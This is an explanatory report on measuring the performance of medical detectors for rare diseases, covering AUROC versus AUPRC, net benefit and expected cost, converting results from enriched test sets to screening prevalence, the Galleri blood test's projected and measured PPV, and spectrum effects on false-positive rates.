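The small difference from the reported 0.035 probably comes from the resampling, since each round sets a new threshold using only about 232 diseased images.

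A false-positive rate of 27% is quite normal with an AUROC of 0.920. The two-bell-curve model also has an AUROC of 0.92, and its false-positive rate at 90% sensitivity is 24%.

Only the resampled versions of the test set represent real-world prevalence, although Jaspers and colleagues describe the test set itself that way. The whole test set is enriched with positives, at 12%. A clinic that relied on its PPV of 0.320 would expect about two false alarms for each diseased image found, but would get about 30 at a ratio of 100 negatives to 1 positive.

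The winning team recalibrated its combined scores for the expected ratio of 1 to 100. This may have made the scores more useful as probabilities, but it cannot have helped the team win, because PPV at 90% sensitivity, like AUROC, depends only on how the scores rank the images. Another team, MEDAI, reported its best AUROC after adding Platt scaling, but the improvement must have had another cause, such as chance differences between training runs.

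The change in prevalence explains most, but not all, of the drop in PPV for one team in the competition, AJLG_ETRI. In cross-validation on the training images, 5% of which showed disease, the team measured a PPV of about 0.25 at 90% sensitivity. This implies a false-positive rate of roughly 15%, which would give a PPV of about 0.06 at 100 negatives per positive. Every team ended below 0.04, so this team's detector must also have separated positives from negatives less well on the new images.

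The organisers chose their scores with the help of *Metrics Reloaded*, a guide to evaluating image analysis. Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) developed it with a consortium of 73 experts through workshops and repeated surveys. Users first fill in a "problem fingerprint", which records details such as how unequal the classes are, whether some errors are worse than others and whether people will use the scores as probabilities. A decision tree then leads them to several complementary measures. For classifying whole images, AUROC is the default for judging a detector across all thresholds. Average precision, an estimate of AUPRC, is an option where predictive values matter. The guide recommends expected cost where errors differ in severity. More than 75% of the experts had to agree on each part of the tree. Maier-Hein and colleagues relied on consensus because, as they acknowledge, no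 method exists for measuring whether one set of metrics is better than another.

### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

The RARE25 winner also had the highest AUPRC on the whole test set, 0.822. With 100 normal images per diseased image, a University of Tokyo team had the highest median AUPRC, 0.532, although its AUROC was almost the same as the winner's. Both comparisons used the same detectors and normal images, so the detector a researcher would have chosen by AUPRC depended on the number of diseased images in the test set.

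Researchers have nevertheless long advised using AUPRC instead of AUROC when positives are rare. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) trace the advice to an aside in a paper by Jesse Davis and Mark Goadrich, who argued that the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, can look too optimistic when negatives greatly outnumber positives. With tens of thousands of healthy people, hundreds of extra false alarms hardly change the false-positive rate but can greatly lower the PPV. Takaya Saito and Marc Rehmsmeier later added that two detectors can have the same AUROC even if one is much better among the highest-scoring cases, a difference that AUPRC does show.

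McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, challenged the advice with three theorems. The first puts both measures in the same form. Take the score of each ill person in turn as the threshold t, and let q(t) be the share of everyone who scores above it. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / q(t)]

AUROC weights false positives equally at all these thresholds. AUPRC divides by q(t), which is small when t is high, so it gives more weight to false positives among the top scores.

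The second theorem applies this to improving a detector. Suppose the detector ranks ten images from most to least suspicious, and the diseased ones rank 2nd and 8th. Average precision is the average of the PPVs at those two ranks, here 1/2 and 2/8.

| | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.563 | 0.375 |
| After swapping 1st and 2nd place | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| After swapping 7th and 8th place | 0.625 | 0.393 |

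Each swap corrects one mistake by moving a diseased image above a healthy one. Both swaps raise AUROC by the same amount, but the swap at the top of the ranking raises average precision about 14 times as much as the other. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on which mistakes matter most in use, and that class imbalance is not the deciding factor.

However, the positive rate affects how strongly AUPRC favours the highest scores, because q(t) depends on it. When disease is very rare, nearly any detector has a PPV close to zero at low thresholds, so most of the area comes from the highest scores. This could explain why the AUPRC leader changed in RARE25. The Tokyo team's detector was probably better among the most obvious cancers, while the winner's produced fewer false alarms in finding the subtler cancers needed to reach 90% sensitivity.

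The third theorem concerns fairness. If the scores are calibrated for a group in which disease is very rare, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be within the higher-prevalence group. In simulations with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by AUPRC mainly improved the ranking of patients in the 5% group, and in one version it made the ranking worse in the 1% group. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups. In tests on four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but there was a mild effect in the predicted direction where prevalences differed more.

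McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC for tasks such as choosing molecules for drug trials, where false positives are expensive and only the top few cases will be followed up. For cancer screening they recommend AUROC, because missed cancers have low scores and raising those scores adds little to AUPRC. This is a good argument against AUPRC in screening, but AUROC also increases with improvements at false-positive rates of 50% or more, which would be useless to a programme that can call back only one person in ten.

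Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC for such cases, which covers only the part of the curve below a chosen false-positive rate, such as 10%. In their simulations, it distinguished between detectors with the same full AUROC and stayed constant when the positive rate changed. AUPRC changed greatly, even after they subtracted or divided by the value expected from random guessing. Van Calster and colleagues object to the partial AUROC because the false-positive rate a clinic can tolerate depends on prevalence and sensitivity. They prefer to report the ordinary AUROC as a measure of ranking and to judge usefulness separately. The published version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted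 risks for people with and without the condition.

The older advice remains common. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that claimed AUPRC was better under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source, and 135 of the 257 that did cite a source cited no paper that made the claim. *TRIAGE*, 2026 guidance on evaluating clinical AI, still describes precision-recall analysis as often more informative for rare conditions. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline from the same year, calls F1 and MCC particularly important for imbalanced data.

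Class imbalance does not raise AUROC, and some recent arguments against using AUROC on imbalanced data are about a different problem. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* says that AUROC can be misleading under imbalance, and cites a prenatal screening study in which standard screening had a high AUROC but poor sensitivity. The test may have ranked the pregnancies well but used too high a threshold.

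*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for tasks that limit the share of alarms that are false, because even a small false-positive rate can push that share above the limit. It also rejects AUPRC, which averages over sensitivities instead of enforcing the limit. The paper instead measures sensitivity under that limit.

*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart-rhythm condition, uses both measures. It selects models by average precision, because a screening tool flags only the highest-ranked cases, and also reports AUROC. It warns against comparing average precision between datasets with different prevalences. Average precision is a reasonable way to choose among models on a single dataset, provided the dataset's positive rate is close to the clinic's. RARE25 shows what can happen when the two rates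 differ.

### Expected cost and net benefit

Neither area says whether a clinic should use a detector. For that, evaluators need the prevalence and the relative harm of the two errors, and two measures take these as stated inputs. At a given threshold,

expected cost per person = π × (1 − sensitivity) × C_FN + (1 − π) × false-positive rate × C_FP

net benefit = π × sensitivity − (1 − π) × false-positive rate × C_FP / C_FN

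As before, C_FN is the cost of a missed case and C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Net benefit counts true positives and subtracts a penalty for false positives. A net benefit of 0.05 is worth as much as finding five ill people per 100 tested with no false alarms. Net benefit equals π − (expected cost / C_FN), so at the same threshold, detectors rank in the same order on both measures.

The table compares the net benefit of the winning RARE25 detector, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 27%, with that of flagging nothing and of flagging every image. Net benefit is given in net true positives per 10,000 images.

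| Positive rate | A missed case is as bad as | Flag nothing | Winner's detector | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (whole test set) | 20 false alarms | 0 | 984 | 785 |
| 1% (100 to 1) | 20 false alarms | 0 | −43 | −396 |
| 1% (100 to 1) | 100 false alarms | 0 | 63 | 0 |

If a missed case counts as 20 false alarms, the detector looks valuable on the enriched test set but does more harm than good at 100 negatives per positive. At that lower prevalence, it is useful only if a missed case is as bad as about 30 to 730 false alarms. Below that range it is better to flag nothing, and above it to flag everything. An endoscopist also looks at the images and would catch some cancers without help, so the detector's real benefit depends on which additional cases it finds. A false alarm that only prompts a second look is also far less harmful than one that leads to a biopsy.

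In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) compared net benefit with F1 for four hypothetical cancer tests. They assumed that doctors would do a biopsy if the risk of cancer was at least 10%, which implies that a missed cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary biopsies.

| Sensitivity / specificity | Net benefit at 20% prevalence | At 12.5% | At 9% | F1 at 20% | At 12.5% | At 9% |
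|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 90% | 0.111 | 0.065 | **0.044** | **60%** | **52%** | **46%** |
| 90% / 60% | 0.144 | **0.074** | 0.041 | 51% | 38% | 30% |
| 95% / 50% | 0.146 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 48% | 35% | 27% |
| 99% / 47% | **0.151** | 0.072 | 0.036 | 48% | 35% | 27% |

F1 is always highest for the test that misses 40% of cancers. Net benefit is highest for the most sensitive test at 20% prevalence and for more specific tests as cancer becomes rarer, because each additional cancer found then requires more unnecessary biopsies. Some researchers use versions of F1 that give more weight to sensitivity, but Assel and Vickers found that no fixed weight could put the tests in the right order at all three prevalences.

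A more general problem, raised by Van Calster and colleagues, is that F1 and accuracy can give wrong probabilities a better score than the true ones. A measure is "proper" if, on average, no set of probabilities scores better than the true ones. F1, accuracy and MCC are not proper at a threshold chosen for medical reasons. In the researchers' example, ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, was tested on 894 women. Its risk estimates were too low on average. Recalibrating them improved every strictly proper measure the researchers examined, but made accuracy, F1 and MCC noticeably worse at the recommended threshold of 10%.

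Expected cost can hide miscalibration when evaluators choose the threshold from the test data. Van Calster and colleagues describe a version that uses whichever threshold gives the lowest expected cost on those data. For ADNEX this was 6%, although the stated costs implied 10%. The lower threshold compensates for scores that are too low, but doctors who follow the 10% rule would still make the wrong decisions. Net benefit, as normally used, keeps the threshold at 10% and so penalises the error. Godau and colleagues avoided the problem by recalibrating the scores and then setting the threshold from the costs, and in their experiments expected cost carried over well to new prevalences.

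### Averaging over uncertain prevalences

A developer who supplies many hospitals has no single prevalence to use when calculating net benefit. Flores and colleagues propose averaging net benefit over a plausible range of prevalences. They call this measure the DCA log score, after decision curve analysis, which plots net benefit against the risk threshold.

Users set the lowest and highest prevalence they consider realistic and how serious a false positive is relative to a false negative. The measure corrects the detector's scores for each prevalence in the range, applies the threshold that follows from the relative seriousness of the errors, and averages the results. It spreads the weight evenly over the log-odds of the prevalence, so in a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000 and half above. A formula gives the average from the scores without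 repeating the calculation at each prevalence.

For example, suppose two tests give only a yes or no, and a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms. The prevalence could be 0.5%, 1% or 2%, which are almost evenly spaced in log-odds. The figures are net true positives per 1,000 people.

| Sensitivity / specificity | 0.5% prevalence | 1% prevalence | 2% prevalence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
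| 90% / 95% | 2.0 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 8.0 |
| 70% / 99% | 3.0 | 6.5 | 13.5 | 7.7 |

The two tests do equally well at 1% prevalence, and the more sensitive one does better on average across the range. But the more specific test is still the better choice for a hospital at the low end of the range. Places with more disease have the most influence on the average because there is more benefit to gain there.

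Flores and colleagues average over prevalence only and keep the cost ratio fixed. Averaging over both is possible, but the formulas are hard to interpret and slow to compute, and the paper leaves a practical version to future work. Hospitals that disagree about how bad a false alarm is would therefore need a separate result for each cost ratio.

Flores and colleagues demonstrate the approach on predictions of death in intensive care. The model had a higher AUROC for African American patients than for white patients, but it was less accurate for them across the range of prevalences because their scores were badly calibrated. Only about 10% of the patients were African American and about 10% of all patients died, so the researchers treat the result as an illustration and draw no firm conclusion about the model.

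## How are results from an enriched test set converted to screening conditions?

Converting results from an enriched test set to screening conditions takes only simple arithmetic. The reliability of the converted results depends mainly on how the researchers chose the healthy people in the test set and how many they included.

### Study designs for rare disease

Researchers who test a detector for a rare disease mostly use one of three designs:

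- A consecutive screening cohort includes everyone who comes for screening over some period. It gives sensitivity, specificity, prevalence, PPV and the number of false alarms directly, but it has to be very large to include enough ill people.
- A case-control set combines people known to be ill with people believed to be healthy, and the researchers recruit each group separately. They decide the ratio between the groups, so the set contains no information about prevalence, and its own PPV means nothing elsewhere. It can estimate sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratios and AUROC if both groups resemble the people a clinic would see.
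- A subsampled cohort starts as a consecutive cohort, from which researchers keep all the ill people and a known fraction of the healthy ones. The Swedish mammography set with five healthy examinations for each cancer is an example, with about 11% of the year's healthy examinations. Since the researchers know the fraction, they can estimate everything the full cohort would have shown, though less precisely.

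Subsampling spares researchers from collecting and reading thousands of healthy scans, but they still need to find out who in the whole cohort is ill before they can keep every positive case.

### Three ways to convert the results

Suppose 10,000 people attend screening and 100 of them are ill. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 900 have a harmless finding that looks like the disease, such as a benign lump. The detector flags 90 of the ill people, 270 of the 900 healthy people with such a finding (30%) and 225 of the other 9,000 healthy people (2.5%). Its overall false-positive rate is 5%, and its PPV is 90/585, or about 15%.

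Now suppose that researchers keep all 100 ill people but only a random ninth of the healthy ones, 1,100 people in all. The detector flags 55 of these 1,100. In this enriched set the PPV is 90/145, or 62%. There are three ways to get back to 15%:

1. Use the PPV formula with an outside prevalence. The test set gives a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and a disease registry or survey gives a prevalence of 1%. The PPV is 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99).
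2. Weight each person by the inverse of their chance of selection. Every ill person was certain to be in the set and counts once. Each healthy person had a one in nine chance and counts nine times, so the 55 false positives stand for 495.
3. Resample to the target ratio. Keep the 1,100 healthy people, draw 11 ill people at random, calculate the PPV, and repeat many times. On average the detector flags about 10 of the 11, alongside the same 55 healthy people.

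The methods agree here because the researchers chose the healthy people at random. The table shows the results when researchers don't choose them at random, with false positives in brackets. The correct PPV is 15% in every case.

| Healthy people in the test set | With a look-alike finding | Without one | PPV by formula | PPV by weighting | PPV by resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random ninth | 100 (30) | 1,000 (25) | 15% | 15% | 15% |
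| Everyone with a look-alike finding, 1 in 45 of the rest | 900 (270) | 200 (5) | 3.5% | 15% | 3.5% |
| Only people without a look-alike finding | 0 | 1,000 (25) | 27% | 27% | 27% |

Developers often add difficult healthy cases to test a detector's limits. In the second row, this raises the test set's false-positive rate to 25%. The formula and simple resampling correct the ratio of ill to healthy people but not the distorted mix of healthy people. Weighting corrects both, because people with a look-alike finding count once and the others count 45 times. Researchers could get the same result by calculating a false-positive rate for each group and averaging the two rates, weighted by the groups' proportions in the cohort.

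No method can convert the results if people with findings that resemble disease had no chance of being selected, because reweighting can't account for people who are missing from the test set. Case-control studies that recruit healthy volunteers can have this problem, and readers can't detect it from the results.

Google's 2020 mammography study, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* by Scott McKinney and colleagues, used inverse-probability weighting to correct for how its American test set was sampled. The set had 3,097 women, 22% of them with cancer, and it included a much larger share of the women who had biopsies than of those who hadn't. Healthy women whose mammograms had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy were therefore heavily overrepresented, which would have made the unweighted specificity too low. After weighting, the software's false-positive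 rate was 5.7 percentage points below that of the radiologists who had originally read the mammograms. The later British studies of Google's software are not a direct check on this figure, because they used different women and set thresholds for each centre.

Weighting makes estimates less certain. In the second row of the table, 5 false positives represent 225. Chance alone could easily have produced 2 or 11 instead of 5, and the 95% range for the PPV runs from about 10% to 21% even if every other number is exactly right.

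Any reader can use the formula, because it needs only a published sensitivity and specificity. Weighting and resampling need each person's result, but they also work for AUPRC, the Brier score and other measures that use the whole range of scores. Readers can easily mistake the spread between rounds of resampling for the full uncertainty. If every round reuses the same healthy people, as Jaspers and colleagues did with the normal images in RARE25, the spread does not include uncertainty about the false-positive rate.

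### How many healthy people does a useful estimate need?

Uncertainty about the false-positive rate usually adds the most uncertainty to the converted PPV. If a detector correctly clears 285 of 300 healthy people, its specificity is 95%, with a 95% interval of about 92% to 97%. At 1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, even this narrow interval means the PPV could be from about 10% to 23%.

Uncertainty about sensitivity affects the PPV far less than uncertainty about specificity. If the detector finds 90 of 100 ill people, the interval for sensitivity is about 83% to 94%, and the PPV varies only from 14% to 16% across that range. Prevalence matters as much as specificity. With the other figures fixed, the PPV is 8% at a prevalence of 0.5% and 27% at 2%.

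The odds form of Bayes' rule divides by the false-positive rate, so an estimate of that rate that is 20% too high makes the odds that an alarm is correct about 17% too low. A study therefore needs enough healthy people to estimate the rate precisely. The precision depends on F, the number of false positives in the test set. F typically varies by about √F, so the 95% range is roughly the estimate ± 2/√F of its value. That is about ±50% with 15 false positives and ±20% with 100.

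| False positives in the test set | Healthy people needed at 95% specificity | Healthy people needed at 99.5% specificity | 95% range for a PPV of 15% | 95% range for a PPV of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 300 | 3,000 | 10–23% | 38–62% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 13–18% | 45–55% |
| 400 | 8,000 | 80,000 | 14–17% | 48–52% |

A useful estimate of the false-positive rate requires a reasonable minimum of about 100 false positives. The lower the rate, the more healthy people must be tested to reach that number. A detector that produces no false positives in 300 healthy people could still have a false-positive rate of about 1%, which would mean a PPV of only 48% in the example. Several images from the same patient provide less information than the same number of images from different patients.

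Published intervals do not always include this uncertainty. *Accuracy of Smartphone Camera Applications for Detecting Atrial Fibrillation* (O'Sullivan, Grigg and colleagues, 2020) combined ten studies of apps that check the fingertip pulse for an irregular heartbeat. Of the 3,852 participants, 24% had atrial fibrillation, and six of the studies used a case-control design. The researchers therefore used two outside estimates of the prevalence of undiagnosed atrial fibrillation in people aged 65 and over. They projected a PPV of 19.3% at a prevalence of 1.3% and 37.5% at 3.2%.

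The published 95% interval for the PPV of 19.3% is 19.2% to 19.4%. The interval for specificity was 92.4% to 97.7%, and that uncertainty alone would let the PPV range from about 14% to 35%. The published interval is probably so narrow because the calculation treated sensitivity and specificity as exactly known and applied them to millions of people. The 19.3% is also slightly lower than the pooled estimates imply. A sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 95.8% give a PPV of 23% at the lower prevalence, while 19.3% corresponds to a specificity of about 94.8%.

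### Disease that nobody looks for

All three conversions assume that researchers know who in the test set is ill. In screening they often don't, because people who test negative seldom have a biopsy or other definitive test. The resulting distortion is called verification bias.

Among the same 10,000 people, the detector flags 90 ill and 495 healthy people, and it clears 10 ill and 9,405 healthy ones. If everyone with a positive result had a biopsy, along with a random tenth of those with a negative result, the biopsies would find 1 of the 10 missed cases and confirm that about 940 of the cleared people are healthy. A researcher who counted only people with a biopsy would get a sensitivity of 99% instead of 90%, a specificity of 66% instead of 95%, and a prevalence of 6% instead of 1%.

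Inverse-probability weighting can also correct this, by counting each biopsied person with a negative result ten times, but the corrected estimate depends on a single missed case. If the random tenth had included two, the estimated sensitivity would have been 82%. The correction also requires that doctors choose whom to biopsy at random, or at least for reasons the researchers have recorded. In practice, doctors are more likely to biopsy people with symptoms.

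Most screening studies can't justify biopsies for people with negative results, so they wait to see who is diagnosed later. If a test detects 90 of 100 cases and only 4 of the 10 it missed are diagnosed within a year, its sensitivity appears to be 96% instead of 90%. Longer follow-up finds more of the missed cases, but it also counts people who developed the disease after the test. The measured prevalence and sensitivity therefore both depend on the length of follow-up. McKinney and colleagues followed women for 39 months in Britain and 27 in the United States, because British women have mammograms less often.

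The PPV measured in a screened population is largely unaffected by this problem because it depends only on people with positive results, nearly all of whom have further tests. It is therefore a good check on projections from enriched data.

### Galleri's projected and measured PPV

Galleri, a blood test from the company GRAIL, is one of the few detectors with both a published projection and large screening studies. It detects chemical marks that tumours leave on fragments of DNA in the blood. A machine-learning classifier then assesses whether the pattern of marks suggests cancer and predicts where in the body the cancer started. GRAIL sponsored all the Galleri studies described here.

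In *Detecting Cancer Signal Across Multiple Cancers With One Blood Draw*, Klein, Richards and colleagues (2021) tested a multi-cancer blood test on a case-control set of 2,823 people with cancer and 1,254 without. Sensitivity was 51.5% and specificity was 99.5%, or about 6 false positives. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that were correct, was therefore more than 99% in this set. For Americans aged 50 to 79, they projected a PPV of 44.4%, with an interval of 28.6% to 79.9%.

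The study replaced the test set's share of cancers with the annual number of new cases in a national registry. It also adjusted for stage, since the test found 17% of stage I cancers and 90% of stage IV cancers. This adjustment weights the ill people instead of the healthy ones. The confidence interval is very wide because there were so few false positives. By the rule of thumb above, measuring a specificity of 99.5% requires about 20,000 healthy people, 16 times as many as the study had.

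Three later studies gave the test to people with no suspected cancer. *Blood-based tests for multicancer early detection (PATHFINDER)* (2023) covered 6,621 American adults. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) describes PATHFINDER 2, which had 32,007 people in its main analysis. NHS-Galleri randomly assigned 142,250 people in England to yearly testing for three years or to usual care. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports how the test performed in each round.

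| | PPV (95% interval) | Specificity | True positives per 1,000 tests | False positives per 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection from case-control set | 44.4% (28.6–79.9%) | 99.5% | about 4 | about 5 |
| PATHFINDER, early version of the test | 38.0% (29–48%) | 99.1% | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| PATHFINDER 2 | 60.3% (54.5–65.8%) | 99.6% | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| NHS-Galleri, first round | 58.0% (54.4–61.6%) | 99.6% | 6.0 | 4.3 |
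| NHS-Galleri, second round | 50.4% (46.1–54.7%) | 99.6% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| NHS-Galleri, third round | 45.8% (41.7–49.9%) | 99.5% | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Every measured PPV falls inside the projected interval, but the interval is so wide that this is weak evidence for the projection. The specificity result is more impressive. Specificity stayed within a fraction of a percentage point in the later version of the test, even though the healthy people in the case-control set were on average about nine years younger than the participants in NHS-Galleri.

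The first PATHFINDER study began with an earlier version of Grail's blood test. According to CLP's *Final results of Grail’s multi-cancer early detection blood test revealed*, the refined version detected cancer in the same way except for a new threshold for blood cancers. Nabavizadeh and colleagues report that the refined version had a PPV of 43.1% and a specificity of 99.5% in PATHFINDER. A change of less than half a percentage point in specificity was thus enough to move the PPV by five points.

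Another blood test, CancerSEEK, also shows how a small difference in specificity can change PPV substantially. *Liquid biopsy, multi-cancer early detection, and artificial intelligence* reports that the test found 26 cancers in 10,006 women, with a specificity of 98.9% and a PPV of 19.4%. With Galleri's specificity and the same 26 cancers, the PPV would have been about 37%.

The first-round results in England were better than the projection, probably because the projection used incidence instead of prevalence. Incidence counts only the cancers diagnosed in a year, but a first round of screening also finds cancers that have been growing unnoticed for longer. Later rounds should be closer to the projection because the first round has already found some of these cancers, and the third round's 45.8% is very close to the projected 44.4%. Papers in this field commonly put incidence into the PPV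 formula. *Evaluating Stacked Methylation Markers for Blood-Based Multicancer Detection*, for example, does so for a different set of DNA markers.

Sensitivity, however, was lower in the screening studies. It was 51.5% in the case-control set but 39.3% in PATHFINDER 2, and in NHS-Galleri it fell from 37.2% in the first round to 26.7% in the third. Nabavizadeh and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly. The case-control study tested people whose cancer was already known or strongly suspected, while the screening studies counted any cancer diagnosed within 12 months as present at the time of the test. The mix of cancers also differed. In the case-control set, the test detected 64% of the cancers found through symptoms but only 18% of those found by screening.

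In the third round of NHS-Galleri, 1.5% of participants had a cancer diagnosis within a year. A projection combining that share with the unadjusted sensitivity of 51.5% and the specificity of 99.5% would have given a PPV of 62%, but the actual PPV was 45.8%. The share diagnosed within a year and the specificity changed little between rounds, so most of the fall in PPV from 58% to 46% came from the drop in sensitivity. Sensitivity dropped because the test had already found many of the cancers that were easier to detect.

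### What follow-up changes in the Galleri results

Measured PPVs also depend somewhat on how long researchers follow participants. In the first round of NHS-Galleri, 303 people had a false-positive result. Neal and colleagues found that 54 of them were diagnosed with cancer during the next two rounds, 44 of them in a location the test had predicted. At the trial's overall rate, 303 people would have had about 9 diagnoses. Some of the 303 therefore probably had early cancers that doctors couldn't find at first. Counting all 54 as true positives would raise the first-round PPV from 58% to 66%.

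PPV also depends on what counts as a case. The English cancer registry records new cancers but not recurrences, so a positive result caused by a returning cancer counted as a false positive. Including recurrences raises the first-round PPV to 60.4%. PATHFINDER 2 included them, so 60.4% is the fairer figure to compare with its PPV of 60.3%.

Sensitivity and prevalence have to cover the same period. In the first round, 1.6% of participants had a diagnosis within 12 months, and the test had flagged 37% of them. Over the three years, about 4.3% had a diagnosis. Using the three-year figure with the 12-month sensitivity would give a PPV of 79%. But even if the 54 later diagnoses count as successes, the first test's sensitivity for all cancers diagnosed over three years was only about 16%. Many of those cancers may not have existed, or may have been too small to detect, at the time of the first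 blood sample.

The projected number of false positives depends less on these choices because nearly everyone screened is healthy. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial*, a paper on the trial's design, estimated that testing everyone in England aged 50 to 77 each year would produce about 100,000 false positives. The trial later measured an average false-positive rate of 0.45%, which would produce about 90,000.

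An accurate PPV doesn't show that screening helps patients. *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that NHS-Galleri missed its main goal because the group that had the test did not have fewer stage III and IV cancers overall, although it had fewer stage IV cancers. The day after the results on test performance appeared, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 7 to 2, with one abstention, that Galleri's probable benefits outweigh its risks. *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers' backing* (Kelly, 2026) reports that they were more divided on whether it is effective, voting 6 to 4 in favour.

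## Does the false-positive rate stay fixed when the population changes?

Galleri's specificity barely changed between the case-control set and the screening studies, although its sensitivity fell. Many other tests are less stable, and their false-positive rates can rise or fall several-fold when they are used on a different kind of patient or with different equipment. The formulas for converting PPV and correcting scores assume that ill people look the same in every population, and that healthy people do too.

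### Borderline cases and the spectrum effect

A spectrum effect is a change in a test's sensitivity or specificity caused by a different mix of cases within the ill or the healthy group. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) attributes it to the fact that many diseases are a matter of degree. For example, doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting blood sugar reaches 7.0 mmol/L, but someone at 6.9 is hardly healthier than someone at 7.1. Because every measurement contains some error, a test misclassifies people near the cut-off much more often than people far from it. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on how many people are near the cut-off.

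Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a trait like blood sugar and a test that measures it imperfectly. They counted a person as ill if the true value was 7 or more. In the first simulation, the true values followed a bell curve, and they changed prevalence by sliding the whole curve up or down. At low prevalence, most ill people were only just above the cut-off and most healthy people were far below it. As prevalence fell, sensitivity therefore fell and specificity rose, each varying by about 30 percentage points.

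The second simulation used a curve with two well-separated humps, one for healthy people and one for ill people. This separation can arise in a case-control study that recruits patients in hospital and controls in the community. The test looked better because few people were near the cut-off. At 20% prevalence, it had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the first simulation.

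Usher-Smith and colleagues show what this means for a family doctor with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. One report compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and gives a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another, from the general population, gives 72% and 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, the two reports lead to very different expectations per 1,000 patients:

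| | Case-control report | General-population report |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 97 | 72 |
| False positives | 27 | 72 |
| PPV | 78% | 50% |

Both columns already use the correct prevalence, so the PPV formula cannot remove the difference. Most orthopaedic patients don't have coughs and colds, so few would have the viral infections that a test might mistake for bacterial ones.

### Healthy volunteers and referred patients

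A detector's false-positive rate can rise or fall when it moves into screening, depending on where the people without the disease in its test set came from. Volunteers chosen for their good health rarely have conditions that resemble the disease, so the rate usually rises when the detector is used on the general public. It usually falls if the test set came from patients referred by a doctor, because they have such conditions more often than the general public.

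The earlier example of look-alike findings shows both effects. The detector flagged 30% of healthy people who had a harmless finding such as a benign lump, and 2.5% of those who didn't. Suppose its sensitivity is always 90%, and a developer uses each group below to predict the PPV at 1% prevalence:

| Healthy people in the test set | Share with a look-alike finding | False-positive rate | Predicted PPV |
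|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 0% | 2.5% | 27% |
| People attending screening | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Patients referred to a clinic | 60% | 19% | 5% |

Only the second row gives the right answer for a screening programme. A developer who relied on the volunteers would expect half as many false alarms as the programme will get, and one who relied on the referred patients would expect nearly four times as many.

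Referral can greatly change the false-positive rate of a cervical smear. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) analysed 1,781 women who all had a smear and a close examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Disease was present in 5% of the 1,320 women who came for routine screening and 62% of the 461 whom doctors had referred after an abnormal smear. The smear's false-positive rate was 6% in the screening group and 40% in the referred group, and its sensitivity was 70% in the screening group and 93% in the referred group. Predicting the PPV in screening from the referred group's sensitivity and false-positive rate would give about 12%, but the actual PPV was about 40%.

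Part of that gap arose because the people reading the smears knew which women had been referred. When pathologists read them again without the clinical history, the false-positive rates were 8% and 23%, a gap of 15 percentage points instead of 34. The second reading also used two pathologists and a consensus, which may have helped narrow the gap. Still, software that sees only the image may vary less between settings than a doctor who knows the patient's history.

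Referral can also distort the false-positive rate when it depends on the test result. *Test accuracy of faecal calprotectin for inflammatory bowel disease* examined 5,970 stool tests from British general practice. Specificity was 61.5% overall but lower among the 52% of tests that led to a referral, because most patients whom doctors did not refer were true negatives. Suppose a test flags 50 of 1,000 healthy people, and doctors refer all 50 but only half of the other 950. The false-positive rate among referred patients would then be 9.5% instead of 5%.

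Doctors often test for blood clots by measuring D-dimer, a substance the body produces when it breaks down a clot. Even among patients without a clot in the lungs, D-dimer levels change from one healthcare setting to another. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* (Geersing, Takada and colleagues, 2022) pooled the records of 35,248 patients with a suspected blood clot in the lungs. The last column gives the median D-dimer level in patients who turned out not to have one.

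| Setting | Prevalence | Median D-dimer without a clot (ng/ml) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care without a referral | 7% | 328 |
| General practice | 9% | 440 |
| Referred to hospital | 20% | 606 |
| Already in hospital or a nursing home | 24% | 1,000 |

A common cut-off of 500 ng/ml would flag fewer than half of the patients without a clot in the first two settings, but about three quarters of them in the last. Patients already in hospital or a nursing home more often had cancer or recent surgery, both of which can raise D-dimer without a clot in the lungs.

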